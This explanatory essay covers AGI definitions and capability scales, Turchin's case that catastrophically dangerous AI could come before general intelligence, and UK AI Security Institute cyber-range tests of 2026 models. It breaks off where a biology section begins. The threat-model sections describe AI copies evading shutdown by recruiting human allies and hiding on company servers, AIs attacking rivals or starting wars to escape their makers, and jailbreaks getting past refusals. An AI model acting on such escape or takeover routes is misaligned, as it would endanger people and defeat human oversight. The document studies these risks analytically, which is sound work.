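# From narrow AI to superintelligence: dangerous systems short of general intelligence and the case for a rapid transition

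## The scale from narrow AI to superintelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things that require thought in people, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or planning a route. Researchers compare AI systems partly by how well they perform and partly by how many kinds of task they can do, and use three terms to describe the range. A narrow AI, such as the chess program Stockfish, performs well only within one task or a limited family of tasks. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches capable humans across most cognitive (as opposed to physical) tasks. No system is generally accepted as an AGI, although some researchers have applied the term to chatbots since 2023. A superintelligence is far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and none exists.

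AGI, the middle term, is the hardest to define. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and could replace human intelligence in nearly any operation. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. Groups have since defined it in different ways. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses a similar definition. Others define AGI only by what a system can do, without reference to the economy.

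The choice greatly affects timelines, the forecasts of when a given level of AI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, describes takeoffs lasting anywhere from days to years.

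### Scales of ability

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied the usual definition of the term, focused mainly on the top of the scale. According to *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading-group guide to the book's third chapter, he distinguished three ways a mind could exceed a human one. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but faster, so the outside world seems very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and improves as it gains members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do work that other animals cannot.

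The three forms suit different tasks. In the guide's example, a person working at ten times normal speed finds a single fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel are only a little quicker than one. Bostrom held, though, that each form could eventually produce the others, so all three could accomplish the same things in the long run. One reader of the guide doubted that collectives scale so well. By that reader's count, significant scientific advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about as much. Another reader, a physicist, replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. The count is informal, but the worry about scaling is serious because a large population of AI researchers would be this kind of collective.

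Bostrom's forms are categories, so they don't measure how far a particular system has come. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper also cited as "Levels of AGI", proposed a grid for that purpose. The rows show performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people, and the columns show generality, or the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard.

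| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow examples | General examples (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Crowd-work platforms staffed by people |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
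| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish, AlphaFold | None (this cell is superintelligence) |

The grid's percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so it compares a system's English prose with that of fluent, literate writers, not the whole population. A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it performs far better on a few. Morris and colleagues therefore rated the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging, although they judged them Competent at short essays and simple programming.

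Morris and colleagues left open what counts as "most" tasks. They expected the required share to be very high but short of 100%, and they published no list of tasks and no test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, credits their grid with making generality explicit but finds the link between percentiles and levels underspecified. It also notes that the choice of tests and any later revision remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the grid. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality in several steps instead of using the grid's narrow and general columns. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a later review, they did so because Morris and colleagues had treated generality as a binary property, when breadth comes in degrees.

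*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead draws on human intelligence testing. It defines an AGI as a system whose thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as that of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built over a century by working out which test results tend to rise and fall together. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the theory, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory and the storage of new long-term memories. Each is worth ten points, and a system that scores 100 is an AGI.

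GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, its 2025 successor, scored 57%. GPT-5's scores varied widely between abilities. It got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and nine points out of ten for general knowledge, but only four for visual processing. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

A simple sum can hide a failure of that kind. As Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge, a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore reworks the score to require adequacy across all the abilities, using a formula whose exponent can give weak abilities more weight. A plain average of GPT-5's ten results is 57%, but their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is zero because one of the results is zero. Neither figure is more correct than the other, since the average measures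 how much of human ability a system has and the geometric mean shows whether anything essential is missing.

Google DeepMind proposed another scale in 2026. In it, Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties, which overlap with the list of Hendrycks and colleagues but add attention, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) and social cognition. They propose to test a system on private questions that it cannot have met in training, give the same questions to a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and report the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. This would supply the direct human comparison that earlier schemes lack. The scale is probably the best designed of those described here, but as of March 2026 it had no results for real systems, and the paper profiles only imaginary ones. Burnell and colleagues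 also judge that existing tests do not cover learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition well enough.

The two groups also disagree about tools, though their lists don't show it. Burnell and colleagues would test a whole system, including any search engine or calculator built into it, though they admit that a system that looks up a historical date is no longer showing its memory. Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter, and call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses search to compensate for unreliable recall, or a very long input to compensate for absent memory. They say this gives a brittle illusion of generality. The stricter view seems right for understanding a machine's mind, but a test of what the machine could do to the world should include its tools.

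### Why a single ladder misleads

On the DeepMind grid, Stockfish is a Superhuman Narrow AI because it plays chess better than any human and can do nothing else. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, is in the same cell because it does that one job better than the world's top scientists.

A leading general model of late 2026 is harder to place. Morris and colleagues rated only systems of 2023, so any rating of a later model is an inference from their rule. Such a model writes substantial working programs and has proved theorems that had defeated specialists, which puts it at or near Superhuman on those tasks. But its overall level depends on how well it performs across most tasks, and on that basis Competent AGI looks defensible while anything higher looks generous. Even Competent is open to doubt, because Morris and colleagues count the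 ability to learn new skills among the requirements of generality. Burnell and colleagues observe that many current systems learn only during training or from the material they are given, and so do not retain what they learn in use. A strict judge might rate the model Emerging for that reason alone.

These three systems are hard to rank on a single scale. Placing Stockfish above the general model implies that Stockfish could draft a contract, while placing it below implies that the general model would win at chess, which it might do if its makers let it run Stockfish.

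Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) suggest a way to measure it in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread. The result is how many standard deviations the model is above or below the human average. On a 2025 mathematics competition, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, so it was 1.99 standard deviations above average. On a set of visual puzzles, it was 1.02 below. The jaggedness index is the spread of these results across tasks, in this case 1.50. It fell to 0.91 for the next model, Gemini 3 Pro, because performance improved much more on the puzzles than on the mathematics. The paper gives these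 figures only to illustrate the method, and two tasks can hardly support a trend, especially as the mathematics comparison is with experts and the puzzle comparison is not.

Their reading of the grid is still useful. It treats a system's level of AGI as a floor and its special strengths as spikes above it. Two systems with the same floor can have very different abilities, and the order in which the spikes appear may matter as much for safety as their height. In the 2023 paper, Morris and colleagues already gave the example of a system that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning.

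### How wide is the human range?

The time AI should take to go from ordinary human ability to the best human ability depends on how far apart those two levels are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, thinks they are close together. In *My Childhood Role Model* he contrasts two diagrams of intelligence. The everyday one runs from the village idiot to Einstein. The one he prefers puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end of a line that continues far to the right. He argues that people mistake a small stretch of this line for the whole because they deal socially only with other people. If he is right, an AI that advances at a steady pace will seem stupid for a long time, then pass Einstein soon after it passes the village idiot.

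Anatomy gives the picture some support, since all human brains share one basic design and even a mouse has a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. But when Yudkowsky showed his diagram to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". A commenter on the forum LessWrong, bob unwin9, gave a reason. The village idiot and Einstein share most of their fast, automatic abilities. Both learned the grammar of their native language as children without lessons, and both can read other people's intentions. They differ more in slow, conscious reasoning, which may depend heavily on skills that a culture has taken a long time to develop. In the commenter's experience, a good reasoner does more of this reasoning in half an hour than an average person does in a lifetime. That figure is only an impression, but the distinction is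 a good one, and it suggests that the human range is narrow for some abilities and wide for others.

A rough check against history suggests the same thing. Suppose that GPT-2, released in 2019, was about as able as a chimpanzee, and that GPT-4, released in 2023, was somewhat above Yudkowsky's "village idiot". His spacing would then imply an Einstein within a year or so, but none appeared in 2024. In mathematics, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 four points out of ten, with none for calculus, and GPT-5 all ten. By late 2026, general models were proving theorems that specialists could not. AI therefore took more than three years to go from below an educated adult to beyond most experts in mathematics, roughly as long as it took to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4. But GPT-5 still scored zero for storing new memories. The animal comparisons are loose and the diagram's axis has no unit, so this check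 doesn't refute anyone. It does show that how long AI takes to cross the human range depends on the ability.

### Danger before generality, and a short passage beyond it

If abilities arrive unevenly, a system could become catastrophically dangerous before it is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues name several types of AI that might come either before or after AGI, including one that can engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and one that can carry out multi-stage cyber campaigns against power grids or financial systems. Alexey Turchin, who uses the term "Dangerous AI" for any AI able to cause or enable a global catastrophe, has argued at length that such a system could precede general intelligence, and some authors think one could exist before 2030. Morris, Altman and colleagues are more cautious because planning a biological attack, for example, takes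 both reasoning and specialist knowledge, and rarely rests on one narrow skill. On that view, the danger a system poses depends on its weakest abilities as well as its strongest.

A separate claim is that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence could be short. One reason to believe this would be that human abilities span only a narrow part of the scale. The more common reason is that AI may take over the work of building AI, so that each system helps to make a better one. Hendrycks and colleagues use the name "Recursive AI" only for a system that can do all of this work without people, and they think it could lead to superintelligence. Whether the step is short is independent of whether narrow systems are dangerous. A tool for designing pathogens could cause harm even if AI improved slowly, and a very rapid transition could start from a system that had never hurt anyone.

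## The argument that a catastrophic system need not be generally intelligent

Turchin (2021), in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, defines Dangerous AI by its effects, as any AI powerful enough to create a risk of global catastrophe. This definition avoids the disputes about what an AGI is, which complicate the usual approach of predicting when AI will become dangerous by asking when AGI will arrive. A Dangerous AI need not be conscious or able to improve itself, and it might fail the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Turchin adds that lacking some human features could even make such a system more dangerous.

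His stricter definition, later in the article, is an AI that speeds up the creation of weapons of mass destruction by several orders of magnitude and so makes a global catastrophe almost inevitable. The looser definition fits his argument better, because he accepts that an AI able to cause a catastrophe may never do so.

### Falling difficulty and rising capability

Turchin never writes the argument out in steps, but it amounts to this:

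- Premise 1: An AI's danger depends on what it can bring about, whatever the range of tasks it can do.
- Premise 2: Causing a global catastrophe gets easier as other technology improves.
- Premise 3: AI gets more capable.
- Premise 4: The difficulty of catastrophe could fall below the level of general intelligence before AI reaches that level.
- Conclusion: An AI could become dangerous before it is generally intelligent.

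The second premise is the most original. Turchin writes of the "computational complexity" of omnicide, the killing of everyone, which he treats as a search for the simplest method that would work with the tools available. Better tools make the search easier. For instance, new systems for reading and synthesising DNA make it easier for any bad agent, human or machine, to produce a dangerous pathogen. In 2008 Yudkowsky had assumed that an AI would need something far more advanced, such as molecular manufacturing or a solution to protein folding, but Turchin thinks that easier ways exist. He could also have pointed out that AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, is a narrow AI.

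The fourth premise is only implicit in the article, yet the conclusion depends on it, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that general intelligence sits at 100 on a scale of ability, that causing a global catastrophe today takes 150, and that the best AI stands at 20 and gains 10 points a year. If the difficulty falls by 10 points a year, AI reaches the required level after six and a half years, at 85, and is dangerous while still short of general intelligence. If the difficulty falls by only 5 points a year, AI becomes dangerous at about 107, some months after becoming general. If the difficulty does not fall at all, AI becomes dangerous only at 150. Rising capability and falling difficulty therefore make it likely that AI will become dangerous at some point, but not necessarily before it becomes general. Turchin rightly leaves both possibilities open, writing that "perhaps" a narrow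 AI would be enough, or a general one just above human level.

If the difficulty of causing a catastrophe is below human level, people can cause one without any AI. Turchin accepts this and gives accidental nuclear war as his example. A system less general than a person therefore has to add something that people lack. It might be better than any expert in the one relevant field, give expert skill to people who never had it, or work much faster. All of these are possible because AI abilities are so uneven. A single scale from 0 to 150 doesn't show this, since a system could be at 40 overall and at 160 in the relevant skill.

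### An agent, a tool and a state

Turchin describes three ways in which an AI could become dangerous, and they support his conclusion to different degrees.

One route to catastrophe is an AI that acts on its own, probably on the internet, and does most human tasks better than people do, which Turchin calls a "robotic mind". It could copy itself billions of times and build an economy that outcompetes the human one, or it could begin to improve itself. But a system that beats people at most tasks is an AGI on any ordinary definition, and Turchin calls it one in the paper's abstract. So this route shows at most that an AI could be dangerous before it is superintelligent.

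A tool that helps people build weapons is a better example. Turchin imagines an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, which is entirely benign but could tell anyone how to make a nuclear weapon from easily available parts. It becomes dangerous as soon as a reckless person has access to it. He lists biological, nuclear and cyber weapons, lethal autonomous drones and nanotechnology, and adds the manipulation of people. Because the tool needs no goals of its own, the argument doesn't assume that AI might escape human control, an idea whose plausibility Bareis, Ackerl and Heil call highly contested in a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers. A narrow system could plausibly be enough. Turchin expects the first Dangerous AI to be something of this sort, perhaps a narrow AI for biology in the hands of terrorists, and expects an AI that improves itself independently to take about five years longer.

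The remaining route is a state that joins AI to weapons and surveillance it already has. Turchin reasons that neural networks learn from human data, which mostly limits their intelligence to about the human level. But their power also depends on the information, money and weapons they can use, and a nuclear-armed state has plenty of all three. Its AI would not need to guess at what it can observe, escape to get hardware, or build its own weapons. Turchin fears that such a system could slowly drift away from its makers' aims. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* describes a related danger, in which a government introduces surveillance to stop rogue users of AI and then extends it into totalitarianism.

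It is less clear how intelligent the state's AI would have to be. Turchin's heading mentions "mild superintelligence", but he describes a military planner, an economic planner and an analyst of surveillance data working together, and each could be fairly narrow.

### Why plan for the earliest date?

If the median forecast for AGI is 2060, then by that forecast anyone who finishes preparing that year has a 50% chance of being too late. Turchin compares the problem to predicting when a bridge will collapse, because engineers need to know the earliest time it might happen rather than the average time. He suspects this view is unpopular because it leaves so little time to prepare.

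Taken literally, though, the earliest possible date is always tomorrow, so Turchin needs a cut-off. He uses a 2016 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. In the early years, the survey's probability curve for the arrival of human-level AI rises almost linearly, by about 1.25 percentage points a year. Counted from 2018, that gives 5% by 2022, 10% by 2026 and 15% by 2030. It also gives about 0.003% for any single day, which is already too high by the strict standard he takes from a 2004 paper by Adrian Kent. Turchin answers that nobody can do much about tomorrow, and that rushed measures, such as a quick attempt at a ban, could damage slower work that would achieve more.

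Turchin sets the cut-off at a cumulative probability of 5% in the body of the article but 10% in the abstract. The choice moves the date by four years on the survey's line. He derives neither figure. His closest justification for 5% is a comparison with full-scale nuclear war, which he puts at around 1% a year, with a large margin of error. He argues that preventing dangerous AI deserves a comparable effort, especially as its probability is growing.

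Turchin also says that the estimate should be updated because no AGI had appeared by 2021, but he doesn't calculate the new figures. Assuming the probability rises in a straight line, 5 of the 100 percentage points had passed without an AGI by the start of 2022. Of the remaining 95, 10 fall before 2030, so the chance of an AGI by then becomes about 10.5%, and the date by which the chance reaches 5% moves from 2022 to late 2025. These results are close to the dates he gives in 2021, which he also bases on trends in hardware, neural networks and world history.

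The larger difficulty is that the survey's respondents estimated when AI would outperform people at all tasks, which is a much higher bar than Dangerous AI. If Turchin's main argument is right, the survey's dates are too late for his purpose. But he also assumes that human-level AI is dangerous as soon as it exists, while admitting that it might take years to become a dangerous superintelligence. That delay would make the dates too early. The article does not show which error is larger.

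An early date for an AI catastrophe is easy to mistake for a prediction. According to proto.life's *5 ways to save humanity from a malicious AI* (2021), Turchin thought that an AI would most probably not try to eliminate humanity in the next 100 years, but that it could happen in as little as ten. The two statements are compatible, but only the second matters for deciding how soon safeguards are needed.

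The bridge analogy leaves out one drawback of acting early. Closing a bridge early inconveniences drivers, but preparing for early AI may mean giving up a better plan for a worse one. Turchin recognised this in *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI*, the preprint of the article's first version. He cited an estimate by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, that a rigorous theory of AI safety would take a decade of mathematical research, and he feared that dangerous AI might arrive sooner. He offered a "plan B" of controls, international agreements and simpler safety methods, which he described as much less likely to work. A sensible planner would presumably divide effort between the two plans, and would need the whole range of dates to do so, not just the first 5% or 10%.

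### How the dates disappeared and came back

Turchin posted an early draft, *Near-Term AI risks predictions*, for comment. In it, he expected roughly human-level performance around 2022 to 2024 and thought some form of superintelligence might appear before 2030. One reader suggested a title very close to the one he used in 2021. The journal *Futures* published the article in 2019 under a blander title and without the headline dates. Its reviewers had advised Turchin to remove specific predictions in case they encouraged states to pursue more capable AI.

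The preprint's abstract therefore says "the coming 10–20 years". But the preprint still gives the survey's probabilities for 2022, 2027 and 2030, and a summary table still lists 2021, 2022 and 2025 as the earliest dates from different methods. By 2021, Turchin judged that secrecy no longer served a purpose, since states had already committed to AI and others had published similar forecasts. He restored the missing dates and put "before 2030" in the title.

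In the preprint, the third and "most important" kind of Dangerous AI is one that can start an intelligence explosion by improving itself. The 2021 version replaces this with the nuclear-armed state, a scenario Turchin recommends partly because it does not rely on self-improvement, which he now counts among the "less probable" events. The argument therefore depends less on the debate about rapid takeoff. The preprint also cites an opposing estimate, by T. Baumann, of less than a 1% chance that dangerous AI would emerge within a decade.

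### Other arguments for danger below superintelligence

Several other authors have argued that catastrophe does not require superintelligence. Most of them have in mind a general system of about human ability, so they agree only partly with Turchin.

The work closest to Turchin's is his own earlier paper with David Denkenberger, a researcher on global catastrophes. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* sorts several dozen scenarios by the power of the AI involved. Narrow AI might spread through critical infrastructure as a computer virus, fail inside a nuclear command system or help with dangerous biotechnology. A "young" AI, somewhat above human level, might start a war to escape its makers. A "mature" AI, already in control of the world, might pursue a badly chosen goal. Methods designed to control a superintelligence would probably not work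 on narrow AI, because it depends on people. But Turchin and Denkenberger think the risk peaks later, between the first self-improving AI and the moment when one or more AIs gain global power.

Bostrom had focused on a "decisive strategic advantage", enough for an AI to dominate the world completely. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, adds a "major strategic advantage", enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society. He defines such a risk as one that might do serious damage to human well-being on a global scale and kill ten million people or more. To pose that risk, an AI needs only certain "crucial capabilities", such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation. Sotala argues that an AI need not excel in every dimension of intelligence, just in the ones that matter. This is his reply to the common objection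 that superintelligence is a confused idea because intelligence has many dimensions.

He also explains why an AI might attack before it could expect to win. If several rival AIs exist, one that waits risks losing everything to a stronger one, so attacking may be its best option even with a poor chance of success. A failed attack could still kill hundreds of millions of people. In the full chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala (2019) therefore warns against focusing only on world domination. Turchin equates the major strategic advantage with his Dangerous AI, but Sotala is discussing AGI, though sometimes a "dumb" one.

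Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, bases his argument on the number of AI copies rather than on special skills. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines a system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the computers used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and multiply further.

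Karnofsky argues that switching off the servers might not stop the AIs, because they could recruit human allies to rent property and machines for them, or conceal what they were doing on a company's own servers. He doesn't think a balance of power between different companies' AIs would help either if the AIs cooperated against people. His argument depends heavily on the assumptions that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and can coordinate, which he states openly but leaves for another essay to justify. He shows that human-level ability might be enough for a population of AIs with that goal. He doesn't show that a narrow system would be enough, because every copy in his scenario is generally intelligent.

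A more formal treatment comes from Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, declines to use the concepts of AGI and superintelligence, on the grounds that his subject is catastrophe and not cognitive milestones. He lists six capabilities that might allow AI to take over the world, adapted from Bostrom: amplifying its own intelligence, strategising, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and producing economic value. A seventh characteristic is the possession of dangerous goals. He then writes the risk as

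R = P_T(C1, …, C6) × P_K(C7)

where P_T is the probability that the AI is able to take over, which depends on the six capabilities, and P_K is the probability that a catastrophic takeover follows if it is able. If both were 10%, for instance, the risk would be 1%.

Baum concluded that the language models of mid-2024 fell well short of what a takeover might need, above all in planning. His conclusion covers only those models, but his method still applies. It also shows that how dangerous a system seems depends heavily on the kind of catastrophe considered. Baum counts a model that helps a human hacker as a mere tool, and so as a small takeover risk, whereas Turchin counts a sufficiently good tool as a Dangerous AI. Baum comes closer to Turchin when he considers larger systems with language models as components, since the whole might have a set of capabilities that no single part has.

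### Extinction or catastrophe?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky tie the risk of extinction mainly to superintelligence, as does more recent work in that tradition. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book's first premise is that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), Soares called for an international ban on research towards superintelligence. According to a critical review in Lawfare, the questions the book leaves open include what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

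The premise that a superintelligence would be enough to destroy humanity does not contradict Turchin, because something less might also be enough. But there is good reason to think that extinction in particular would require great capability. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that AI would have difficulty causing human extinction. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that he and his colleagues found extinction possible but extremely difficult, and that they judged nuclear war an unlikely route to it and pandemics a bigger threat. Turchin and Denkenberger make a similar concession about narrow AI, that a virus affecting only one domain, such as home robots or power grids, would not cause an extinction-level catastrophe. That would take many such viruses at once, or one able to affect almost all computers, designed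 to do as much damage as possible.

Turchin's article is weakest here because he moves between two standards. He defines danger as the ability to cause a global catastrophe, but measures difficulty by what it would take to kill everyone. If a catastrophe means ten million deaths, as it does for Sotala, the case that it doesn't require superintelligence is very strong. Sotala observes that whoever is authorised to use a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with only human intelligence. The case is much weaker for extinction, which a narrow system acting alone seems unlikely to cause.

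### Would anyone use it?

An AI that can help cause a catastrophe will do so only if someone or something uses that ability. Turchin concedes that "the ability does not mean necessity", and notes that global nuclear war has been possible for decades without happening. But he argues that if a powerful system is widely available, the law of large numbers will lead to every possible use of it.

Turchin's reply is stronger for technologies with many users. Suppose each user independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is about 63% with a million users and one in 100,000 with ten. A weapons-design tool that anyone can download resembles the first case, while a system that a few governments guard closely resembles the second. The reply therefore applies mainly to the tool, and it is weaker where developers can restrict access or make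 the system refuse dangerous requests. For the state, Turchin relies on a different mechanism, in which rivalry and the speed of events push people to hand over decisions.

When he writes that Dangerous AI is possible before 2030, he therefore means only that a catastrophe would become technically feasible by then. In Baum's terms, this is a claim about something like P_T, and the probability of an actual catastrophe must be lower.

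### Defences, and the missing measure

Turchin's second premise accounts for technology that helps an attacker but largely leaves out technology that helps everyone else, though the difficulty of causing a catastrophe depends on both. Sotala points out that the level of skill with biological weapons that would pose a major risk depends on how good the world's defences are. RAND researchers have examined some possible defences, including highly protective respirators, air-cleaning systems and networks that could detect any pathogen. If such measures spread fast enough, causing a catastrophe could stop getting easier, or even become harder. Similarly, the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have been enough for world domination in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

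However, a defence helps only once people have paid for it and put it in place. Turchin and Denkenberger think the outcome may depend on how quickly the threat appears. If malicious AI software appears gradually, antivirus companies can prepare for it and people can turn off their most vulnerable systems. A sudden breakthrough or a synchronised attack would leave no time for either. This is a fair answer, but it makes the second premise a guess about whether attackers or defenders will move faster in each field, rather than a general law.

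There is no agreed way to check that guess. Turchin gives "computational complexity" no unit and never estimates it. He bases his dates on AI's progress towards human level, which is only one of the two curves. Because many kinds of dangerous AI cluster around roughly human-level AI, he proposes in the preprint to measure the distance to danger by how much human work AI can do. That measure is reasonable for the independent agent but poor for a narrow tool, which might be dangerous when AI can do hardly any human work, or still harmless when AI can do most of it.

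Better measures may be hard to find. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the possible causes, can report experts' judgements of likelihood only where they exist. Baum suspects that some of these questions have no real experts. He also doubts that there is a definitive list of what an AI would need for a takeover, and thinks that if there were one, nobody should publish it in much detail. He suggests tracking the separate capabilities and treating a large change in any of them as a warning. This replaces an unmeasurable total with skills that researchers can test, though it would not show where the two curves cross.

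## What tests of current systems show about destructive capability

Hacking is the easiest capability on Baum's list to test safely, because researchers can build an imitation network and have a model attack it. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest imitation network without human help in every run they completed.

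### Breaking into an imitation company

The network, called Zero Energy, imitates the IT systems of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The builders had left a weak route for models to find in earlier tests but left none in Zero Energy, so a model had to find its own way in, link many steps together and recover when one failed.

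| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

At 95% confidence, twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, so luck can hardly explain the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released only in July. Both Astra models cost roughly $10 to $11 an hour to run, so the newer one was cheaper because it was faster. Its best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news reports compared those five hours with the five months the institute spent building the test, which, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, is a different task from passing it. Nobody has published how long a skilled human team would need to pass it.

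Progress over 2026 was fast. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the first version completed it in three of ten attempts and a later version in six. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute took this second model's success as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models. By November, the Astra models were reliably solving a range that the institute considers significantly harder, although it can't measure how much harder.

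The models also treated the network as an open problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. The institute had never seen this behaviour in its ranges before.

These results have important limits. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, so the test measures what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get from them. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security staff watching for intruders, so the test doesn't show whether a model could stay hidden or do lasting damage in a company that was actively defending itself. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login credentials, but in effect they began as an attacker who already has a foothold. Of the three limits, this error probably matters most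 for the claim that the models can break in unaided, since getting the first foothold is part of breaking in. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately.

The models had no internet access, which made the test harder for them. The network was smaller than most company networks, which gave them less to explore but also fewer ways in. The institute considers its results a lower bound on what the models can do.

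Results on real software are more mixed. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges that use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, two and a half times as many as the previous generation, GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 34. GPT-6 Astra failed to solve the other 62%.

### What a "Critical" rating means

OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, whose highest level is "Critical". A model can reach that level in cybersecurity in two ways. One is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks with no human involved. The other is to invent a new attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal. Models up to GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only "High", the level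 below.

Zero Energy is evidence for the second route. The models received a goal, devised an attack that nobody had prepared for them, and completed it. The institute says its results support OpenAI's Critical rating of both Astra models. The first route requires success against many real critical systems, which a test on a simulated company can't establish. Irregular's results bear more directly on the first route, but they are far from conclusive because most of the challenges went unsolved.

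"Critical" therefore describes a skill and does not mean that a model could cause a global catastrophe in Turchin's sense. An intruder in one medium-sized company can steal its research or halt its work, but killing people on a large scale would require a great many such intrusions, or a few against especially dangerous targets.

OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, with stronger protections. Thesis9 reports that the public version has tighter limits on higher-risk requests, and that only vetted security professionals can use a more permissive one. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but 8.5% of requests still got through, and a patient attacker may try many times.

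### Biology: chatbots and design tools

Turchin expected the first Dangerous AI to be something like a narrow biological tool used by terrorists. The evidence on biological risk is harder to interpret than the evidence on cyber security, because nobody can ethically run the full test and because two very different kinds of AI are involved.

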